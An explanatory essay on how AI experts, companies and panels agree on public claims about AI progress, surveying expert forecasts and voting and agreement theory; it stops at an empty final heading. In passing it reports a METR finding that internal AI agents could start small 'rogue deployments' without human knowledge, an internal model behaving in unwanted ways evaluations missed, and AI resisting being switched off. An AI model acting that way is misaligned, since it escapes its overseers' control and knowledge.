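# How AI companies and researchers reach agreement before they speak publicly about AI progress

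## What does it mean for AI experts to agree before speaking in public?

Much of what the public knows about artificial intelligence comes from the people who build or study it. The most capable general AI models come from a few "frontier AI companies", including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. These companies publish reports on their new models, and their employees write essays and sign open letters. University researchers publish papers, and governments appoint panels of scientists to survey the field. Most of these texts have several authors or signatories, who often disagree about how capable AI is, how fast it is improving and how dangerous it may become. They have to agree on what to say together before they publish.

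When AI experts agree before speaking in public, they produce a shared position, which is a claim that the members of a group accept as the group's, whether or not each of them believes every part of it. An engineer who finds one sentence too strong may accept it because the rest of the document seems worth publishing, and readers can't tell this from the finished text. How strong the text is as evidence depends partly on what kind of claim it makes and partly on who signed it.

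### Four kinds of claim

A capability claim is about what an AI system can do now. A forecast is about what AI systems will be able to do later. A risk claim is about how likely and severe a harm from AI is, and a recommendation is about what somebody should do.

A single document can contain a capability claim, a forecast, a risk claim and a recommendation. One example is *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about AI systems that help to develop their own successors. Favaro and Clark wrote that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 managed software tasks that take a person 12 hours, and that if the trend holds, AI systems in 2027 could handle tasks that take a person weeks. They also wrote that an AI able to build its successor unaided might make it more likely that humans lose control, and they recommended that the world give itself the option to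 slow or pause frontier development.

A reader can accept the 12-hour figure and still reject the forecast, the risk claim and the recommendation that follow it, because each depends on an assumption that the test results can't establish. The forecast holds only if the trend continues. Favaro and Clark describe a future in which it doesn't, for lack of chips, energy or a new idea, though they think this is unlikely. The risk claim depends on how well safeguards will work. The recommendation depends on what rivals would do. Favaro and Clark warn that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up, so two researchers who agree on the probability of a disaster could still want opposite policies.

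Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model in April, made claims about the model's abilities, risks and release, and anyone who had heard only one of them would have guessed the others wrongly. Anthropic described a "striking leap" in abilities, including the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. It also concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Yet it decided not to release the model to the general public, and said in a footnote that its own safety policy had not required this. These claims are consistent because the "low" ratings covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) and automated research, while Anthropic withheld the model because it was worried about cyberattacks.

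Companies also change their risk claims for reasons that have little to do with capability. When Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

### Who is speaking, and whom they commit

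When a company publishes a statement under its own name, it commits the organisation, and outsiders can compare its later conduct with what it said. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) stress this benefit of disclosure in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. The statement does not commit each employee, nor can employees commit the company when they speak for themselves. Both kinds of statement can appear on the same web page. Favaro and Clark's essay includes remarks by Anthropic staff, with a note that these are individual views and not official positions.

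People who speak in a personal capacity do not commit their employer. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the words "Currently I believe" to introduce the view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. That wording formally leaves OpenAI uncommitted, but readers will still take a chief scientist's opinion as a clue to what the company knows, and they are probably right to. Individuals can also speak in large numbers, as when more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

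A paper with several authors commits all of them to the whole text, but not their employers or the colleagues they thank for comments.

Appointed panels are unusual because they can publish a joint report that no member fully endorses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the second *International AI Safety Report* with more than 100 experts and with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Its list of industry reviewers includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Yet according to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual who wrote or advised on it, or any government. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a newer panel of forty members, carries a similar notice that they serve in their personal capacities and that "no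 member is expected to endorse every single point". This seems a reasonable compromise for covering so many countries and disciplines, but readers cannot attribute a given sentence to a particular member. Neither panel prescribes policy, so its members do not have to agree on recommendations.

### Consensus, majority, compromise and minority view

Consensus means that nearly all members of a group agree on the claim itself. A majority means that more than half voted for it, so nearly half may have voted against it. Compromise wording is text that everyone accepts because it omits the disputed point or states it vaguely. A minority view is a dissenting judgement that the group publishes alongside its main conclusion.

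Groups often plan for more than one kind of agreement. The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the rules for the first edition of the report that Bengio chairs. The chair had to seek consensus among the advisers and, if that failed, decide the matter alone. Advisers who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes instead that an advisory council aim for consensus, settle for a two-thirds vote if necessary, and record dissent in footnotes. Without a footnote or a published vote, readers can't tell whether nearly everyone believed a sentence, two thirds voted for it, or the chair imposed it.

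Groups do not always use the words carefully either. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* describes itself as a "majority consensus", which could mean almost any level of support above half. The newer UN panel wrote of "broad consensus". Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel smoothed over disagreements that its mandate required it to document. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and the competing positions. The request seems reasonable, since forty experts from so many fields must have disagreed on some points.

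Companies can also understate internal disagreement. Favaro and Clark wrote that there "isn't full consensus among staff at Anthropic" on whether Claude now writes code as well as people do, but that many believe it is roughly at parity. Later in the same essay, they state this rough parity as fact and don't mention the staff who disagree.

### One finding in several versions

Researchers at Larkfield, an invented company, give an unreleased model 40 research tasks, each of which took one of them about a week. The model finishes 22 to their satisfaction, and somebody proposes the headline "our model completes week-long research tasks". Here is how Larkfield might build on that headline, and what a colleague who accepts the test result could still dispute.

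| Kind of claim | Larkfield's sentence | What remains open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Capability claim | "Our model completes week-long research tasks." | Whether 22 out of 40 deserves the word "completes" |
| Forecast | "Our models will complete month-long tasks within a year." | Whether the trend will last |
| Risk claim | "Such models could speed up AI development beyond our ability to control it." | How likely that is, and how good the controls are |
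| Recommendation | "Governments should inspect such models before companies use them internally." | Whether inspection would help, and who would do it |

Colleagues can disagree even about the capability claim. Some will defend "completes" by pointing to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, whose best-known measure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Larkfield's model succeeded 55% of the time. Others will reply that ordinary readers take "completes" to mean "nearly always completes". They could compromise on "our model can complete some research tasks that take a person about a week". Nobody at Larkfield would object, but that sentence would have been just as true if the model had finished 2 tasks out of 40.

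Different speakers would describe the same result differently. A Larkfield engineer might write in a personal post, "I watched it do a week of my work overnight. These views are mine alone." The engineer's colleagues would report in a paper that it succeeded on 22 of 40 tasks, and add that with so few tasks the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. An appointed panel would probably write that one developer has reported such a result and that outsiders have not yet confirmed it.

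Suppose the panel's 30 members consider the bolder sentence "AI systems can now do week-long research." If 28 accept it, the panel has a consensus, and the other two can add a footnote on, say, how unusual the tasks were. With 18 in favor, the panel has only a majority, and it would give the count in the text if it were being honest.

### What insiders see first

All this matters more because the public often cannot try a frontier AI model and judge it for themselves. Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into wide internal use on 24 February 2026 and published its system card six weeks later, on 7 April. Even then, only selected partners got access. By late June the company had released a newer model in two forms. The form for general use, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that block tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, 2026), so the public still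 could not check what the company had written about the model's abilities in those domains.

People inside AI companies ordinarily see finished models weeks before the public does, and early training data on future models months ahead, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. How much this lead matters depends on the pace of progress. Favaro and Clark estimate that the length of task that models can reliably complete doubles roughly every four months. On that trend, a six-week lead means tasks only about a quarter longer than the public has seen, while a four-month lead means tasks twice as long.

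A company can also release news about a model in pieces, announcing an achievement before it describes a problem. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal model had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. About two months earlier, it had announced that the same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

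The gap may widen. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and some participants said that the wish to earn money from a model, leaks, and a culture of boasting work against secrecy. But if companies do keep these models internal, the public would no longer see the systems that matter most for future progress. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies' internal use of AI affects which models they later release, and when, without the scrutiny that follows a release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that it is unclear whether companies assess internal systems as thoroughly as the ones they sell.

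The law closes only part of this gap. As Charnock and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries, and the European Union's code of practice calls for a description of how a model has been used. Neither specifies which facts about internal models a company must disclose. Companies also publish their own risk reports and occasionally give outsiders access to their models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very robust. The companies could not veto the report, but they chose which of their non-public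 facts could appear in it, and each could have left the exercise without the public knowing.

### Speaking early or speaking together

Someone inside a company who sees something alarming can speak out alone right away or wait until others will say it too. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit after four months and accused frontier companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios counted 142 million views on X, and members of Congress were calling for regulation within about a day. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who stayed at the company, agreed that AI could kill humanity and personally put the chance at more than 10% over the next decade. The public quickly heard what two people thought, but did not learn how many of their colleagues agreed.

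Speaking alone also invites suspicion about motives. Axios noted that when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AI faster, it sounds to critics like a hypocrite or a clever advertiser. A warning shared by competitors is harder to dismiss as one company's marketing, though a determined critic can still dismiss it as marketing for the whole industry.

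But agreement takes time. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes how 195 governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, in assessment cycles that last several years. This procedure wins political support, but it also slows the work and brings negotiation into scientific text. The paper argues that AI needs a faster reporting cycle. AI can certainly advance faster than a large group can agree on a report. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour. That same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which it later credited with 12-hour tasks. Much of the difference probably comes from how the tasks were measured, since the 12-hour figure assumes success only half the time, but some of it may well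 come from the delay of working with a hundred contributors and several rounds of review.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Experts who hold out for consensus make governments more likely to wait. Some groups therefore publish before they have finished. The UK government planned the first international report in two instalments, for the second and fourth quarters of 2024. The United Nations panel labelled its July 2026 text "preliminary" and promised updates through the year, with short briefs on new developments.

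## How far do AI experts disagree, and about what?

Most AI experts expect AI to change society a great deal, and most think its risks deserve serious attention. They disagree by decades about when AI will match people at most work, and their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ by a factor of ten or more.

The size of the gap depends heavily on whom researchers ask. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of AI practitioners took a favourable view of the technology's long-term impact. In a comparable survey of experts that the Pew Research Center published in 2025, 56% did.

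The best running record of expert disagreement about AI is probably the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and has sent its members five or six questions roughly every month since June 2025. In the first three rounds, 339 experts answered: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate. Each question has written rules for judging the outcome, and accurate forecasters win prizes.

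LEAP has selection problems too. Of the experts who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement where worry about advanced AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this and found that their main results hardly changed.

### When AI will match people

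LEAP's latest forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, will arrive come from wave 8, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Experts then estimated when the panel would reach that agreement, assuming it does.

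People who work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) expect AGI much sooner. The organisers of a February 2026 summit on the subject surveyed attendees beforehand, and 59 agreed to have their answers published.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is an older survey that is useful mainly as history. It reports answers from October 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

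| Who | What they put a date on | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders, as Murphy and colleagues summarise them | Human-level or superhuman AI | 2026–2029 |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | AI able to do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 |
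| AI authors, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI authors, 2023 | Machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The last two rows describe almost the same event, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made full automation seem further off. The form of the question also mattered. Respondents who had to name the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years ahead, while those who had to give a probability for each of several fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

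The summit attendees' date is 17 years earlier than LEAP's. Selection explains this better than wording, since people who think powerful AI is far away have less reason to spend their careers on its dangers or to attend such a summit. Wording can't explain the earlier date, because the attendees' definition of AGI included physical jobs, and several of them said that this pushed their dates later.

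Medians also hide how unsure each expert is. On many questions, Murphy and colleagues asked for a range as well as a central estimate. They pooled the ranges into one distribution and split its variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts

Differences between experts accounted for 51% of the total variance in the forecasts, and uncertainty within each expert's forecast for 49%. When asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, a quarter of the experts gave central estimates of 9% or less and a quarter gave 30% or more, while a typical expert's own middle range ran from 9% to 28%. If all the experts adopted the same central forecast but kept their own doubts, about half the variance would remain, so a group that agreed on a date for AGI would still need to give a wide range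 around it.

### How dangerous it will be

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are even further apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The institute contrasts these figures with an estimate it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The summit attendees' median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was also 25%, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

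Some of this gap comes from different expectations about the pace of AI progress. In wave 9, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members to make forecasts for two scenarios, one with slow progress up to 2030 and one with rapid progress. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in wave 10, in June and July, experts expected Americans to live to 85 on average in 2100 if progress is slow and to 95 if it is rapid. So two people who seem to disagree about whether AI is good or bad may partly disagree about how fast it will improve.

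Another part of the gap comes from what people count as a catastrophe. LEAP defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, and its panel gave a 2% chance of one by 2050. When the institute asked the same panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, the median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050.

The headline result of another large study is easy to misread because of how it defines a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the views of 272 experts, about 4% of them from frontier AI companies, in three anonymous rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* dates the rounds to late 2025. The University of Queensland (2026) announced the finding that 18 of 24 types of AI risk have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe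 within five years if nobody acts. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify, but it would fall far short of LEAP's threshold.

### Company researchers and academics

The interviews about automated AI research mentioned earlier provide the closest look at a split between company and academic researchers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere.

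Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, often because it would speed up all the others. Seventeen described much the same route to it, in which models first become excellent at coding, then take on parts of research projects, and finally run whole projects. The interviewees disagreed about the timing and the possible obstacles. Company researchers mostly thought that gradual improvements would be enough. Academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could remove, and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Eleven interviewees mentioned limits on computing power, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas, which many expected to be harder to automate.

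The interviewees also disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. A precise limit, such as a test score, may miss the danger, while a broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. Some interviewees feared that a limit set too early would block useful work. Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency, which makes it a more promising subject for a joint recommendation than red lines.

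Interviewees gave several reasons why views differ so much by employer. Company researchers said that their leaders encourage them to talk about these scenarios, and that they have watched models overcome one supposed obstacle after another. One PhD student said that an academic who raises the same scenarios risks being thought "a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher said that academics fear for their funding. Sceptics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Interviewees at the companies acknowledged that firm believers tend to leave academia and join them.

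Seven company researchers and nine academics are too few to measure a divide between the two groups. Field and colleagues found ten of their interviewees through professional contacts and recommendations, and others through papers and workshops on self-improving AI. People who take the subject seriously are therefore probably over-represented, though the team reduced this bias a little by asking interviewees to suggest colleagues who disagreed with them.

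Murphy and colleagues found no such divide in LEAP. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the differences between them were rarely statistically significant. The two results may be compatible, because only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies and most of LEAP's questions were not about explosive growth. A third survey, led by the economist Ezra Karger, falls between the two. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that, even if AI progresses rapidly, only the AI industry insiders expected annual economic growth above 4%. Klement suspects that some of their optimism is self-interest. The divide is probably real at the frontier companies and weaker in the wider industry, but confirming this would require interviews with far more frontier researchers.

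### Forecasts that events have overtaken

In wave 4 (November and December 2025), LEAP's experts forecast the best AI score on a benchmark of very hard programming problems. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems, or 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The exact score means little with so few problems, but the experts had expected this much progress to take five years.

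In wave 8, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The same experts gave even odds that models would reach eight hours by 2030. If this measure keeps doubling every four months, the rate that Favaro and Clark estimate for AI task lengths, models would reach eight hours around the end of October 2026.

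The most striking disagreement is about mathematics. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems. In November 2026 AI produced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis.

All three forecasts were too cautious, and the institute reports that experts had also underestimated progress on earlier benchmarks. This is a good reason to expect AI capabilities sooner than LEAP forecasts, but a weaker reason to change its forecasts of economic growth or catastrophe, which depend on much more than what AI can do. It also doesn't prove the company leaders right, since most of the dates they predicted haven't arrived.

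### What more discussion could change

Disagreements about definitions are the easiest to resolve through discussion. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Without a written rule, two experts who disagreed could both have cited the order as evidence that they were right.

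Even professional forecasters can misstate their results. The institute behind LEAP asked members what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" to describe AI progress. The first LEAP report presented the answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress by 2030, and the institute later corrected the text.

Differences in evidence are harder to remove. Companies would probably narrow the gap with academics if they showed outsiders more of what they see internally, but experts who see the same evidence often keep their views. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked LEAP's members to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 means an impact comparable to electricity's. Among the experts who answered both times, the average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

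Some experts may not know one another's arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI researchers and engineers and received 111 responses. Of those who responded, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew the idea were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement.

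That seems too hopeful. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer, and worried people may read more about AI safety. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts at random, and none clearly changed opinions. A short text is a weak test of persuasion, but long debates between worried and sceptical forecasters in a 2024 adversarial collaboration also changed little.

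Many of these disputes stem from different models of what AI is and how it improves. Field found two clusters of beliefs. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and others see future AI as an agent that may resist. Experts with opposite models can still agree on a forecast. The institute found that some LEAP members explained the boom in data centres as a bubble, while others credited AI agents, which they expect to greatly increase companies' revenue. These members could sign a joint forecast of how many data centres companies will build while disagreeing about the reason.

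Talk alone probably won't settle such disputes, but experts can agree beforehand on what would change their minds. Twenty-two of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues covered such milestones or evidence. One company researcher wanted to see models complete 40-hour tasks. A PhD student wanted an AI system to invent a new way of training models and show that it works on a large model.

Experiments cannot settle disagreements about values. Some summit attendees did not consider a loss of human control a disaster if AI systems preserved human values, while others thought it would likely lead to extinction. Discussion can reveal such a disagreement, and a group can then leave the disputed recommendation out of its statement.

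Discussion has the least effect on incentives, because it doesn't change who pays researchers or whose respect they need. Field and colleagues anonymised their interviewees, and the institute pays for accuracy, so both gave experts some freedom to disagree with their employer or profession. Experts lose much of that freedom when they sign a public statement.

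## When is agreement among experts evidence that they are right?

Readers of a signed statement learn that several experts accept a claim, but rarely how each came to accept it. Agreement among eleven experts is strong evidence if each checked the claim in their own way, but it may be little stronger than one expert's opinion if they all trusted the same test.

### Majorities and shared mistakes

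In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed why a group can be more reliable than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his jury theorem for a question with one right and one wrong answer. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, so that one person's mistake gives no clue about anyone else's, then a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with its reliability approaching certainty.

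Suppose that 11 experts are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right when at least six of them are. If C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k experts out of 11, the probability is

P = sum of C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k) for k from 6 to 11 ≈ 0.92

The group is right more often than its individual members because the few who err are usually outvoted. By the same arithmetic, a group of poor judges is right less often than its members. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 25% of the time.

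Now suppose that half the time all 11 rely on one shared source, which is itself right 70% of the time. On those occasions they all give the same answer, so 11 votes are worth one:

0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.81

| Number of experts | Majority right if always independent | Majority right if they share one source half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
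| 101 | over 99.9% | 85% |

No number of extra experts can push the last column above 85%.

The shared source also makes unanimity weak evidence. Suppose the claim was equally likely to be true or false before the vote. If the 11 experts were always independent, a unanimous vote for it would put the odds at about 11,000 to 1 in its favour. If they shared a source half the time, the same vote would raise its probability to only 71%. Independent experts would hardly ever all agree, so a unanimous vote would almost certainly come from the shared source. An 8–3 vote would raise the probability to nearly 99%, because the experts could split only if they judged separately. These numbers are extreme because the example assumes that experts copy a source completely, which real experts rarely do, but a few dissenters can still be a good sign.

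Experts can make the same mistake without talking to or copying one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even secret ballots can have common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) considers a case in which the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding jurors helps the group read that evidence correctly but can't make it less misleading. If the evidence points to the truth 80% of the time, and each of 11 jurors has a 70% chance of reading it correctly, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With a million jurors, that would rise to 80%.

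Colleagues at an AI company are much closer to this jury than to Condorcet's. At Larkfield, the invented company whose model finished 22 of 40 research tasks, eleven researchers could each study the results for a week and all conclude that the model can do such work. If the tasks resembled the model's training data, all eleven could be wrong. They may also have learned the same methods at the same few universities, and they all chose the same employer and depend on it. A company that surveys staff about its own model, as Anthropic has done, collects answers that share all these influences.

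Outsiders make shared mistakes too. The median LEAP expert was too cautious about programming, software tasks and mathematics, and surveying another 300 people with similar assumptions would probably not have corrected the error.

Adding a second kind of evidence usually helps more than asking more people to judge the same evidence. If a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and two unrelated sets of tests that are each right 80% of the time both support it, its probability rises to 94%. Larkfield would therefore learn more from new tasks designed by outsiders than from having another hundred employees look at the old ones.

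### Why honest people should not agree to disagree

Experts can also share how confident they are. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people who start with the same probabilities ("common priors") must have equal estimates if those estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

In Aumann's example, two people each see a different toss of a coin of unknown bias. The one who sees heads gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads, and the one who sees tails gives 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

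The proof starts with all the situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge between the two people. If the first person's estimate of the event's probability is 60% in every one of them, the probability across the whole set must be 60%. By the same reasoning, if the second person's estimate is 40% in every one of them, that same probability must be 40%, which is a contradiction.

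In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied how people reach agreement by announcing their estimates in turn. They recall in *Rational dialogues* (2023) that such exchanges always end in agreement, though for a long time there may seem to be no progress.

A small puzzle in Aumann's paper shows why. In an AI version of it, a model is in one of four equally likely states, A, B, C or D, and is dangerous in A and D. The model is actually in A. Ana learns from her test that it is in A or B. Ben learns from his only that it isn't in D. Each knows what the other's test can detect.

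- Ana announces 1/2, and Ben announces 1/3.
- Ana announces 1/2 again. In state C, she would have used Ben's answer to rule out D and announced 0, so Ben now knows that the model isn't in C.
- Ben changes his estimate to 1/2.

Ana looked stubborn, but her repetition gave Ben the information he needed.

Agreement of this kind can still leave evidence unused. Suppose two fair coins are flipped. Ana sees one, Ben sees the other, and each estimates the chance that the coins match. Whatever they see, both say 1/2, so they agree immediately. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known whether the coins matched. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare in their model, where an exact estimate normally reveals the evidence behind it. Real experts give rough estimates such as "around 10%", which reveal much less.

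Confidential evidence is a bigger problem. Aumann assumes that each person knows what kinds of evidence the other could have, and describes what happens when people don't know how many tosses the other has seen. Suppose a company researcher puts the chance of heads at 2/3 and an academic puts it at 1/3. If each has seen one toss, they should meet at 1/2. If the academic has seen one toss but the company researcher has seen 28, 19 of them heads, they should settle at about 65%. Even without knowing how many tosses the other has seen, they could in principle converge, provided they began with the same expectations about how much evidence each was likely to have. An academic who has never seen a company's internal tests has little basis for such expectations, and the company researcher may not be free to reveal even the number of tests.

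The two must also trust each other's stated estimates, which is hard when one of them works for a company that needs investors. They may not share priors, either. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect one another still "disagree heartily", and thought this might be evidence against common priors or a result of systematic biases. So a lasting public disagreement between company researchers and academics doesn't prove that either side is unreasonable, since confidentiality alone could produce it.

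Once people have exchanged estimates and converged, their estimates are no longer independent votes in Condorcet's sense. Ben's final answer in the puzzle depends on Ana's test, so a reader who treats their answers as independent counts that test twice.

### A majority for every premise, and none for the conclusion

Many statements about AI combine several claims, and a group judging such a statement can contradict itself even though none of its members do. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether an unreleased model has a dangerous ability, in this case the ability to find unknown flaws in old industrial software. All three accept that the answer is yes only if the model can find such flaws and this ability is dangerous.

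| | The model can do X | X is dangerous | The model has a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the reviewers vote sentence by sentence, they will report that the model can do X, that X is dangerous, and that the model has no dangerous ability.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma and prove that replacing majority voting with another rule won't remove it. No procedure can guarantee that the group takes a side on every question, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from its other judgements, all three at once, if it must also work for any combination of consistent individual opinions, give no member special weight and give no sentence special treatment.

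A group that wants a coherent report therefore has to give something up. It can let a chair decide, as the rules of the first International AI Safety Report allowed when consensus failed. It can talk until its members' views line up along a single scale, though they may not. Or it can vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows from them, which in the example means reporting a dangerous ability that two of the three reviewers don't think exists.

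Voting on the premises can be the better rule for warnings, although it sounds perverse. If each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, voting on the premises detects a dangerous ability 61% of the time, and voting on the conclusion detects it just under half the time. Voting on the premises also produces more false alarms. When the model can do X but X is harmless, the premise vote wrongly reports danger 17% of the time and the conclusion vote 11%. Reviewers should choose between the rules before they see how the votes fall, based on whether a missed danger or a false alarm would do more harm.

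A group can also avoid contradicting itself by staying silent unless support is very broad. For three linked questions, List and Pettit's threshold is more than two thirds of the members. Exactly two thirds isn't enough. On a panel of 30 people, 20 could accept that the model can do X, 20 could accept that X is dangerous, and 20 could still reject the conclusion. For ten linked questions, the threshold rises above 90%. In a report with many connected findings, a two-thirds vote on each sentence therefore offers little protection against contradictions, and the authors need to check separately that the summary follows from the chapters.

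### Facts that only one person knows

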